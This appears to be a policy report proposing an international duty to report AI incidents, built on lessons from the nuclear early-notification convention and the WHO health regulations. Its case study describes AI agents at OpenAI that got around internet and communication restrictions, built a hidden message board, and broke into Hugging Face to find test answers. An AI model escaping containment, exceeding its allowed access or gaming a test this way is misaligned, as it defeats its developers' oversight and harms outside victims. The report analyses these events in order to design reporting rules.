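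The IAEA's board decided on 21 May 1986 to have government experts draft the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, according to the agency's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). States adopted the convention on 26 September, and it entered into force a month later.

The experts could work quickly because they already had the guidelines to work from. Governments with nuclear industries also had a strong interest in the result, since most considered nuclear power essential and feared that the public would turn against it. The convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and a state could consent simply by signing.

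The negotiators also left out a requirement to report accidents with nuclear weapons because they could not agree on one, but the five recognised nuclear powers promised to disclose any accident that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. The Los Angeles Times quotes Blix calling the text "the common denominator that was achievable today".

Voluntary guidelines on what AI developers should report could give diplomats the same head start after an AI disaster.

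### What the nuclear convention requires

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (NUS Centre for International Law, 1986) lists the facilities and activities it covers, such as reactors, waste stores and the transport of nuclear fuel. The duty to notify applies when radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

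The state must then notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA. It must give the nature and time of the accident and, where possible, the exact location. It must also share any information it has about the cause, the amount and composition of the release, the weather that will carry it, and the steps it is taking to protect people. An affected party can ask for more information. Every party must have a contact point available at all times.

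The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists 136 parties to the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, including four international organisations. Thirty-one of the parties are countries with a working nuclear power plant, or practically every country where a reactor accident could happen. An AI treaty would need the same kind of coverage, but there would be far fewer countries to persuade.

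The convention's weak point is that it does not define "radiological safety significance" and leaves the country where the accident happened to make the first judgment. Boris Shcherbina, the head of the Soviet delegation, said his government had reported Chernobyl late because it had not understood the scale of the accident or realised that the contamination would cross the border. If that was true, an honest Soviet official could have concluded on 26 April that there was nothing to report yet, even if the convention had been in force.

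The Netherlands wanted governments to report any accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant. The Soviet Union evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat on 27 April, so under the Dutch proposal it would have had to report the accident that day, regardless of where it believed the wind would carry the radiation. The conference referred the proposal to the IAEA's board. The European Community adopted a similar rule in 1987, requiring members to report when they take widespread measures to protect the public from radiation.

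Governments have had few occasions to use the convention because serious nuclear accidents are rare. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA note that several events have also fallen outside its strict scope. The IAEA has filled part of the gap by running a 24-hour emergency centre for radiation events of any cause and by holding exercises, such as a 2005 simulation of an accident at a Romanian plant.

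Fukushima exposed further problems. In April 2011 Japan released thousands of tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the Pacific, and South Korea complained that it had received no warning. Diplomatic Courier's *Fukushima, Chernobyl and UN-Sponsored Nuclear Safety Reforms* reports that the IAEA's head said the international emergency framework reflected conditions in the 1980s.

### The ruthenium nobody reported

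In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission. The IAEA asked European governments whether they knew of a source. Many sent measurements, but none, including Russia, reported an incident, according to LobeLog's *Nuclear Russia Scares the World (Again)*.

European regulators used weather data to trace the 2017 release of ruthenium-106 to somewhere between the Volga and the Urals. They joined a commission set up by a Russian institute. The commission met twice in 2018 but reached no joint conclusion about the source. The regulators asked about taking measurements on site and did not get a positive answer, according to *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*, a statement by ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators.

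A 2019 scientific analysis pointed to an accident at Mayak, a Russian complex that reprocesses nuclear fuel and had been making a radioactive source for a physics experiment. Rosatom, the state company that oversees Mayak, denies there was an accident and says inspectors found nothing, according to Science News' *How a 2017 radioactive plume may be tied to Russia*.

Even if the analysis is right, Russia may not have broken the convention. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019) notes that the ruthenium that reached other countries was too dilute to endanger the public. The release therefore arguably had no "radiological safety significance" for any of them. The duty to report depends on the danger abroad, so a serious accident may not have to be reported if the material disperses safely. Operators of similar plants still had good reason to want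 to know what had gone wrong. An AI treaty with a similar threshold would probably not have required disclosure of the intrusion into Australia's health statistics portal, where nobody has found serious harm.

### The four questions in the health regulations

Until 2005 the International Health Regulations required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, which was not among them, spread from China to more than two dozen countries in 2003. The revised Regulations require states to report any event that might become an international public health emergency, whatever its cause.

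States must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza. For other events, officials use four questions in Annex 2:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of completing its assessment. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* explains that national officials have 48 hours to assess an event, and that a state must respond within 24 hours when WHO asks about one. Each state has a national focal point, an office that sends these messages and should always be reachable.

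The Wuhan outbreak of December 2019 easily passes the test. By 27 December a doctor had reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia to the local authorities. Some patients were seriously ill and nobody knew the cause, so the answers to the first two questions were yes, which was enough. The third answer was uncertain because there was no proof yet that the disease spread between people. The fourth was probably yes, since an unexplained pneumonia in China would remind governments of SARS.

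The deadline is harder to apply. Wuhan's health commission sent internal notices on 30 December, and national experts were in the city the next day. WHO found out on 31 December from a statement on the commission's website. It asked China for confirmation on 1 January and received details on 3 January. If the national government first knew on 31 December, its 48 hours for assessment and 24 hours for notification ran out on 3 January. China could therefore argue that it met the deadline or barely missed it, even though at least four days had passed since the doctor's report. The delay before 31 December was mostly local, which is where *Global Public Health Surveillance* predicted delays would arise.

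The delays after China's first report probably did more damage. The Regulations require a state to keep sending details after its first report, including laboratory results. Chinese government laboratories had sequenced the virus by about 3 January, but the genome became public only on 11 January, when a team led by a Shanghai scientist published it. Chinese officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading from person to person until 20 January.

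An independent panel set up by WHO concluded that Chinese local and national authorities could have acted more forcefully in January 2020. It also thought that WHO could have declared an emergency on 22 January, eight days before it did, and that most governments then wasted February. A separate committee that reviewed the International Health Regulations found that poor compliance, especially with duties to prepare for outbreaks, had helped turn COVID-19 into a prolonged emergency. Neither body ruled on whether China had broken the law.

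The first patient in the West African Ebola epidemic probably fell ill in Guinea in December 2013. The government did not report the outbreak until March 2014 because local health workers had not recognised the disease, and secrecy had little to do with this first delay. According to later reviews cited in *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization’s International Health Regulations (2005)*, better preparation and a faster response could have prevented most of the 11,000 deaths.

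### Why officials hesitate to report

*A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) asked every country's focal point in late 2019 what affected the timing of its reports. The survey received 121 replies.

| Factor affecting timely notification | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Concern about how WHO would use the information | 53% |
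| Uncertainty about how to report | 53% |
| Concern about confidentiality | 45% |
| No authority to notify WHO | 41% |
| Political challenges | 41% |
| Damage to the country's image | 40% |
| Damage to tourism or trade | 33% |

More than a third of the offices needed other ministries to clear a notification before they could send it. Another 28% said they usually took 48 to 72 hours to send one after deciding that an event was notifiable, although the Regulations allow 24. Only 5% admitted ever deciding not to report a potential emergency, and one gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact". The real figures are probably higher, because the officials were describing their own conduct.

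The fear of trade and travel losses is reasonable. A 1994 plague outbreak in Surat, India, cost the country roughly $2 billion by common estimates, as other governments stopped flights and refused Indian goods. In November 2021 South African scientists found the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and their government told WHO and the public within days. On the day of the public announcement, Britain said it was suspending flights from six southern African countries, and dozens of other governments soon imposed bans. The Netherlands later found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's announcement. South Africa's government complained, with good reason, that other countries were punishing it for being able to detect variants.

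The Regulations are meant to limit this. A government that significantly restricts travel or trade must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours, and WHO can ask it to reconsider. But WHO can't force it to lift the restrictions, and many governments ignored the rule during the COVID-19 pandemic.

WHO can collect information from the press, doctors and other unofficial sources and then ask the government about it, which gives it a strong advantage over a body that can only wait for official reports. If the government refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, WHO can share what it has with other countries. A health ministry that expects WHO to find out anyway has less to gain from staying silent.

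### The 2024 amendments and the American rejection

In 2022 the United States proposed stricter reporting rules. One would have given a country 48 hours to accept WHO's help with a suspected outbreak before WHO shared its information with others. Governments did not adopt that deadline. The amendments they agreed on in June 2024 created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", a committee to support implementation, and a mechanism to coordinate funding. Each state must also name a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations, which could help focal points that lack the standing to get answers from other ministries. The amendments did not change the four questions or the 24-hour deadline.

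By July 2025 the United States had a new administration, which rejected the amendments, saying that their wording was vague and could give WHO undue influence over American health policy. The American withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the US government's account in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, an article hostile to WHO from the Canadian outlet Rebel News.

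The opt-out worked as intended. The United States rejected the amendments but could not delay them for anyone else, and they took effect for most states in September 2025. WHO can run the system without full American participation because an outbreak can start anywhere, but an AI treaty could hardly work without the United States.

### The Pandemic Agreement and contracts with companies

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. The United States took no part in the final talks, according to the BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*. No state can sign the agreement until governments finish an annex on sharing pathogens. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications.

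Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return receive some of the vaccines, treatments and tests that companies developed from them. In a pandemic emergency, each "participating manufacturer" would aim to make 20% of its production available to WHO as it was produced. It would donate at least half of that and offer the rest to WHO at affordable prices. Legally binding contracts between the manufacturer and WHO would set out these duties.

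The contracts are the part most relevant to AI because they would bind a company directly to an international body, without a parliament first having to pass a law. WHO already has such contracts with influenza vaccine makers under a voluntary framework from 2011.

Governments still disagree about standard contracts. African, Asian and Caribbean countries want them as a guarantee of getting something back, while the European Union opposes them and has criticised a "transactional approach", as Cullinan reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (2026). Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied that there is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has promised.

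Developed countries want to allow anonymous access to pathogens' genetic sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. This would let researchers start work faster, but a company that can download a sequence anonymously has little reason to accept a contract. In September 2026, negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026).

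WHO member states missed their first deadline, in May 2026, for finalizing the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published after a ninth round of talks in November, gives May 2027 as the new target. Further rounds are due in January, February and March, according to the Austrian news report *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (news.at).

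An international AI body that wanted similar contracts would need something to offer developers. It might give them confidential warnings about attacks on other companies, or persuade governments to accept one incident report in place of several. A developer with something to hide could still refuse to sign, so contracts would work better alongside national law than in place of it. The delay over the annex is also a reason to keep a basic duty to warn separate from any bargain over access to AI. Under the Pandemic Agreement, all parts of the pathogen system must start at the same time, so sample sharing has to wait until the argument about vaccines is settled.

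### When the company knows first

In both the nuclear and the health regimes, the deadline for notifying other countries depends on what the government knows. That made some sense in 1986, when the Soviet state owned its reactors. With AI, the longest delay may come before the government knows anything. If a treaty had covered the Australian intrusion and given the American government 24 hours from its assessment, OpenAI could still have waited weeks to report the intrusion without putting the United States in breach. An AI treaty would need a separate deadline for the company.

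The start of the COVID-19 pandemic resembles the AI case in that a private company had early information about the risk. According to the Chinese magazine *Caixin*, a private genomics company had found a new coronavirus in a Wuhan patient's sample by 27 December 2019, and it alerted the hospital and disease control officials. On 1 January, *Caixin* reported, a provincial health official told a genomics company to stop testing samples from Wuhan and destroy those it had. A duty on companies to report to their own government would not have helped much. If Calder had been in such a company's position, a legal right to warn Sudland directly would have made Sudland safer.

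Outsiders are also less likely to discover information that an AI developer withholds. Fallout from Chernobyl set off alarms in Sweden, and the outbreak in Wuhan soon filled the city's hospitals, but a worrying AI test result leaves no trace outside the company. An intrusion leaves traces on the victim's computers, but the victim may miss them, as Australia did. The threat of discovery that pushes health ministries to report early would therefore be much weaker for AI developers, unless employees could report safely or inspectors could examine the developers' records.

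The fear of losing trade would be at least as strong. If Norland reports that Calder's model can break into power grids, other countries may block the model, and Calder's foreign rivals will take its customers. WHO can reasonably ask governments to lift travel bans, because they often do little to stop a virus that has already spread. But blocking a dangerous model until Calder fixes it may be the right response. A treaty could discourage governments from keeping the ban after the fix, but it could not guarantee that Norland would lose no trade by reporting.

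## Drafting a duty to report AI risks

Whether governments choose a resolution or a treaty, its drafters have to decide which developers must report, what triggers a report, how soon it is due, what it contains, who receives it and who may read it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good case for testing the options because both companies involved have published accounts of it.

### Who knew what in July 2026

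In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It barred many of the agents built on them from using the internet or communicating with each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions through a shared internal service that supplied them with software. In July, OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability with its usual safeguards reduced. Some agents that were stuck on the test broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

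The timeline below combines OpenAI's account with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leave each other messages and reach the internet | One team at OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents crash the internal service | OpenAI's security staff |
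| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, and agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face notices an intruder |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack and says it has told law enforcement | The public, but nobody knows whose model it was |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation | OpenAI's security staff |
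| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and contacts Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | Everyone |

The team that saw the messages in May did not get the warning to the right people. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' improvised message board or see why it mattered. They fixed the service and let the hacking tests resume.

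OpenAI also contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The agents had obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, so the known harm was modest.

### Which developers to cover

Most proposals for AI treaties use a compute threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found suggestions ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, while the EU uses 10²⁵ and California 10²⁶. Compute thresholds are practical because training on this scale takes many chips from a few suppliers, so a developer can tell before it starts whether the rule applies, and an outsider has some chance of checking.

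The weakness of a fixed compute threshold is that training a model of a given ability takes less computation over time. Suppose better methods cut the amount needed to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years (10²⁶ ÷ 3²), well below a threshold of 10²⁶. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related point when he vetoed an earlier AI bill in 2024, saying that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

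The parties could address this by putting the threshold in an annex that they can change quickly, but they first need to agree whether to raise or lower it. The threshold has to fall to keep covering every model as dangerous as today's, but it has to rise to keep covering only the leading companies, because they use more computation every year. A duty to warn about help with weapons needs a falling threshold, since a model trained with less computation can be just as dangerous. More companies would then be covered, so the duties of the newly covered ones should be light.

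Proposals also differ on how often to revise the threshold. Among those that Scholefield and colleagues review, one has the parties meet at least once a year, while another recommends a review as often as every couple of months. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, allows faster changes. The head of a new international agency can change a threshold at once if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the agency's council approves it. An AI treaty could use this procedure for emergencies and the Pandemic Agreement's six-month objection procedure for permanent changes.

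A drafter could instead define coverage by what a model can do. This is closer to what governments care about, but nobody can know a model's abilities for certain before training it, and tests are imperfect even afterwards. A capability rule also gives developers a reason not to test. Revenue is much easier to check, and California's revenue test for some duties spares small firms a lot of paperwork. But a laboratory funded by investors could train a very dangerous model without selling anything, so revenue is better for deciding how much a developer must report than whether it must report.

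The Hugging Face case shows why the duty should apply to developers rather than to particular models. OpenAI says a research model it never meant to release mainly caused the incident, though agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, also took part. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the unreleased model may therefore fall outside the EU's rules. A treaty could avoid that argument by covering any company that has trained a model that exceeds the threshold or has shown a listed dangerous capability in a test. The company would have to report on every model it trains or runs, whether or not it releases them.

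### What should trigger a report

| Trigger | When it would have applied in the Hugging Face case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | May or June | Reveals the company's plans but says little about danger |
| Near miss | Late May | Depends on staff recognising what they see |
| Dangerous test result | Unclear, because the hacking test was still running | Rewards companies that test less |
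| Harm | 11 July at the earliest | Comes too late to prevent the harm |

Most existing laws base the duty to report on harm. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined whether the break-in was reportable under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. The break-in injured nobody and did limited damage, so it could qualify only under the category for models that deceive their developer. Arnold and Llerena think it unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or just used every means they had, and they consider the required link to catastrophic risk the hardest part to meet. KQED states more firmly that California's law did not require a report. Either way, Arnold and Llerena convincingly object to the wording because a company may need a full investigation to find out whether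 the definition applies, when the report is supposed to start that investigation.

A harm trigger also works poorly when the developer cannot see the harm. If someone steals Calder's model weights, Calder will know about the theft but probably not about what the thief does next. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) therefore proposes a short list of events that call for an immediate international response even if nobody has been hurt. The events are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of weights, and loss of the developer's control over a model. The idea comes from the health regulations, under which a single case of smallpox is always notifiable.

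Gomez and colleagues applied all eight of their criteria to ten cases, some of them variations on real incidents. Five cases warranted an international response, two warranted a lower-level alert, and three were discarded. One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the paper itself labels a near miss, so even criteria written to catch danger before harm occurs can exclude such a case.

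They also found that judging incidents one at a time hides patterns. Drafters can borrow a remedy from the EU's rules on digital failures at financial firms, which require a firm to add up incidents that share a cause. Under a similar rule for AI, ten escapes through the same flaw would count as one large incident, even if each was too small to report on its own.

Requiring companies to report near misses could produce too many reports. Some researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology want companies to report all near misses, while the Frontier Model Forum would leave most to voluntary channels. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), a summary of a closed meeting of 36 experts, also favours voluntary channels for near misses and mandatory reports for severe incidents.

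A purely voluntary channel would have been a poor choice in May 2026, when the most useful warning was a near miss. A better rule would have the company individually report each near miss in which a model got past a barrier meant to contain it, and report the rest as totals every three months. An agent that reached the internet from an environment meant to be sealed would need its own report, while a failed attempt would be counted in the totals. If the totals rose sharply, the authority could ask the company why.

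Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on risk assessments but sets no minimum standard for them, companies have a reason to do fewer or worse ones. The treaty should therefore specify which tests a developer must run on its most capable models and how often. It should also treat a worrying result as a reason to investigate further. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer exam questions about viruses but be of little use to someone trying to harm people with one.

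The start of a training run is the easiest trigger to apply, because the company only has to count computing operations. The United States had such a rule for runs above 10²⁶ operations from 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. From a routine declaration, the American government would have learned in May or June that OpenAI was training an unreleased model comparable in scale to its best product. The government could not have predicted the break-in from this, but it would have known whom to ask when an unidentified AI agent attacked Hugging Face.

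### When the clock should start

Proposed reporting deadlines mostly run from one day to about two weeks. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests 24 hours for the most severe incidents and 15 days for the mildest. European data protection law gives companies 72 hours to report a data breach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* treats that law as a mature model because it also names the authority to notify and sets fines for failing to report.

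In the Hugging Face case, the starting point of the reporting period would have mattered more than its length. This table assumes that the law covered each event and that the team at OpenAI noticed the agents' internet access on the day it began.

| The clock starts when | 24-hour rule | 72-hour rule | 15-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team sees agents on the internet (26 May) | 27 May | 29 May | 10 June |
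| OpenAI opens a security incident (5 July) | 6 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI links its agents to the attack (20 July) | 21 July | 23 July | 4 August |

The agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July. If the reporting period had started in May, even the slowest rule would have required a report a month before that. A period starting on 20 July would not have required one until the day OpenAI voluntarily went public, even under the fastest rule.

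An American authority would have learned from the reports due in May or June that agents were communicating and reaching the internet against OpenAI's rules. An official could then have asked whether OpenAI had closed the gap before testing the models' hacking skills. That might have prevented the break-in, although an official without technical staff might well have filed the report without acting on it.

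A report on 6 July would have described an outage, exposed credentials and a repair in progress. It could not have mentioned Hugging Face, because the agents had not yet attacked it. The 72-hour report would have been due on the day OpenAI finished its repairs, and OpenAI might have told the authority that the problem was solved, even though the agents were back on the internet that same day.

If the reporting period had started on 20 July, a 24-hour report could have identified little more than the source of the attack. By 23 July OpenAI had reported shutting down all its work with that family of models, which would have been important for the authority to know. By 4 August OpenAI could have added that it had stopped all training of the main model and had found and shut down one more version on 29 July. Its full account took until 26 August, so 15 days would have been too short for a reliable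 explanation of the cause.

Hugging Face would not have received any information under any of these rules alone. It had detected the intruder without help, but a report in early July that also reached potential targets could have warned it.

The drafter therefore has to say whose knowledge starts the reporting period. If it starts only when a senior manager understands an incident, a company with poor internal communication gets extra time. The text could read: "A developer becomes aware of an event when any employee or contractor has reasonable grounds to suspect it." This rule gives a large company a strong reason to build a channel from its test teams to the people who file reports, though it may seem harsh.

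Companies should also have to look for incidents they have not noticed. Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that the EU's code requires signatories to monitor outside sources such as press reports and incident databases. Under such a duty, Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July would have obliged OpenAI to check whether its own agents were responsible. Automatic alerts are not enough, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

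The Frontier Model Forum objects that short deadlines can produce premature and unreliable reports if they are set on the assumption that the company has already found the cause. This is a fair objection to asking for a full report within 24 hours, but not to asking for a notice in that time. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report after the company has dealt with the incident, which also lets its engineers focus on the fix.

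### Who should receive it

The national authority is the natural default recipient for reports because it can compel the company to answer questions. But if it is the only recipient, the information may not reach others who need it or lead to any action. Arnold and Llerena point out that some American state laws restrict officials from passing on what companies tell them about their internal use of models, even though the federal government may need that information most. The Future Society adds that reporting laws tend to be written as if regulators had both the expertise to understand a disclosure and the legal power to act on it, when they rarely have both.

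A treaty can reduce this risk by requiring some messages to go out at the same time. If Calder knows that its model is inside Sudland's power company, it should warn the power company directly while it notifies Norland. Norland should then have a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours, to notify Sudland's government and an international secretariat. If Norland does nothing in that time, Calder may contact Sudland's government itself, and Norland may not punish Calder under its laws for doing so.

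The maker of any flawed software also needs to know about the flaw. In the July case, OpenAI told the maker of its internal software service about one of the flaws on 8 July, before OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face. Other companies around the world may use the same product, so this warning could be the most valuable one for foreign governments. Hugging Face, like OpenAI, is an American company, so a treaty that required warnings only to states where harm had occurred might not have required any.

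It can also be unclear who should send the report. Suppose a company in Sudland builds a customer service tool on Calder's model, and the tool starts leaking bank details. The Sudland company can see the damage but not how the model works, while Calder knows how the model works but can't see the damage. The Future Society found that confidentiality clauses typically stop such companies from seeing each other's data, so each can plausibly blame the other. Calder should have to report the leak once it learns of it, and the treaty should override any contract that stops Calder's customers from giving it the evidence.

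### What a report should contain

The existing American state laws require little more than the date and a short summary in incident reports, while the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* has 29 criteria. Sidhu and colleagues compared several forms and found that they had different purposes. The European Commission's form focuses on identifying the product and initially requires only a tentative cause. The OECD's covers from the start how the system contributed and whether several AI systems were interacting.

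An agreed form can build up in stages, so that nobody has to guess the cause on the first day.

| Stage | Due | Content | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 24 hours | Time, system involved, whether the event is still going on, who may be at risk | National authority, known victims |
| Warning | 24 hours after the notice | What those at risk should do now | Affected states, secretariat |
| Main report | 15 days | Sequence of events, safeguards in use, how the company found out, earlier signs | National authority, with a shorter version for the secretariat |
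| Final report | 60 days after the incident ends | Causes and corrective measures | As for the main report, with a public summary |

The main report should be detailed enough for readers to judge how worried to be. Arnold and Llerena list questions about the Hugging Face case that outsiders could not answer in July, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. Every form should include the last question, because an honest answer would have revealed the late-May observations.

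Dates in a report can be unclear. Sidhu and colleagues note that the "end date" on the European form could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. They also suggest that companies mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.

Drafters also have to choose between tick boxes and free text. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incidents involving AI agents, recommends avoiding narrative text to protect privacy and using categories broad enough that each contains a fair number of reports. That makes sense for statistics, but a list of categories drawn up in 2025 would not have included agents that build their own message board. The form should have tick boxes, so that reports can be compared, and a narrative section that fewer people can read.

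### Secrecy and fear of liability

A detailed report about an unfixed flaw would help attackers, and a report on a new training method would help rival companies. The usual solution is tiered access, as in the table above. Sudland's power company would learn which system to disconnect, but only the software's maker would learn exactly how the model got in. The maker would have a set period to fix the flaw before the details were shared more widely.

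Access limits do not stop an authorised reader from misusing the information. Norland's intelligence service might want to keep the flaw for its own operations, and a trade ministry might pass Calder's methods to a local competitor. The Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to use the information they share only for listed safety and security purposes. A treaty could impose the same limit on governments. Because a breach would be hard to detect, a company should never have to send model weights or full training code with a report.

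Removing a company's name from a risk report will not protect the company much. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to European aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, protect the people who report, and require the removal of identifying details. With thousands of aircraft flying, an anonymous report about a faulty valve could come from almost anyone. But only about twenty companies train frontier models, and anyone who follows the industry could probably guess which one had lost control of an agent swarm. Delaying publication and combining several companies' figures into totals would hide more.

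AI developers have reason to fear lawsuits. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging public nuisance and violations of the state's unfair competition law. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" and alleged that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs. OpenAI had described missed signs in its own account in August. Its spokesperson said the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Whatever the merits of the case, lawyers at other companies will have noticed that OpenAI's openness did not protect it from being sued.

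*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests protection from liability, or credit for good faith, for companies that disclose near misses. The aviation rules mainly protect individual staff, and exclude those who act wilfully or with severe disregard for an obvious risk. An AI treaty could protect employees in the same way. It could also give companies a narrower protection, by barring authorities from using a prompt and honest report as evidence against the company that filed it. Prosecutors, and victims seeking compensation, could still prove the same facts from other evidence.

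Employees also need a way to report when their company will not. The Future Society wants laws to void non-disclosure agreements when they stop people from reporting AI hazards to the authorities. The MIRI draft goes further and provides anonymous channels to the international agency and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. An engineer who tells a foreign government about a flaw that Norland wants to keep secret could face prison at home, so asylum may be justified even in a disclosure treaty.

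The Frontier Model Forum also wants to ensure that sharing information in a voluntary forum does not trigger a duty to report, since companies would otherwise say less there. A drafter can accept most of this by making the duty depend on the event itself. Telling other companies about a serious incident such as an escape, for example at an industry meeting, would then neither create a duty to report it nor fulfil an existing one.

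### What published drafts require

| Text | What it requires | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It (MIRI draft) | Reports before training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations, and a ban above that | An international agency, and other parties if it finds a violation |
| Scholefield and colleagues (Conditional AI Safety Treaty) | Audits of models, security and governance above a compute threshold | A network of national AI safety institutes |
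| Gomez and colleagues (escalation criteria) | International action on listed events, serious cross-border harm and some near misses | Other governments, through coordination or an alert |

MIRI's draft has the most detailed reporting article. Before a training run in the middle range, a state must give the agency all the training code, an estimate of the computation, and supervised access to the data. The run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, but the agency can extend its review as often as it likes. The agency keeps the report confidential unless it finds a violation, in which case it gives all parties enough information to judge for themselves. A state that receives a complaint from another must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.

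These procedures would be useful in a disclosure treaty, but the thresholds would not. The leading models are well above the draft's ceiling, so it would ban the models a disclosure treaty most needs to cover and would collect reports on much smaller ones. Its reporting article is also closer to a licence than to a duty to report, since the agency can refuse or pause a run. The draft describes its numbers as guesses and says that its authors are not experts in international law. A later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), adds a plan for reaching the full agreement in stages, which might let governments start with reporting alone.

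The main criticism of any compute-based draft is that computation is only a rough guide to danger. Scholefield and colleagues cite Sara Hooker, who stresses that the link between computation and ability is an observed pattern, not a scientific law. They accept computation as a first filter and then rely on audits. Their treaty would let the network of safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

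Audits could reveal weak security before an incident, whereas incident reports come afterward. An auditor at OpenAI in June might have noticed that one team's warning had led to no action. But the treaty relies heavily on safety testing, which is an immature science. The UK AI Security Institute, which would presumably belong to the network, has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have also written treaty proposals, answer that developers should have to provide evidence of safety, so that doubtful test results count against them. That rule is reasonable for permission to train a model, but developers can be required to report risks without having to prove that their systems are safe.

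The escalation criteria come closest to an annex on incident notification, though they are not a treaty. Scope is their weakest point because they accept the exclusions in existing law, although they add none of their own. One of those exclusions ruled out a case of military AI targeting, and a state could use it to withhold a report about a civilian model that its army had borrowed.

Loss of the developer's control is on their list for immediate escalation, so the agents' first access to the internet in May could have qualified. But in the stress test, an autonomous agent in the loss-of-control category led only to an alert, and people could easily have disagreed about OpenAI's agents too. Gomez and colleagues stress that a trigger is useless if nobody has the information it depends on. In this case, the people in charge of the response lacked that information, although one team had it.

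## Checking reports and penalising silence

If Calder keeps quiet about an escaped model, Norland has to learn some other way that it should have received a report. A routine declaration has a due date, so everyone can see when one is late, but a missing incident report looks the same as a month without incidents. Weapons inspectors have struggled with both problems for decades. Bodies that deal with money laundering and the ozone layer have found ways to put pressure on governments without going to court.

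### What chemical companies declare

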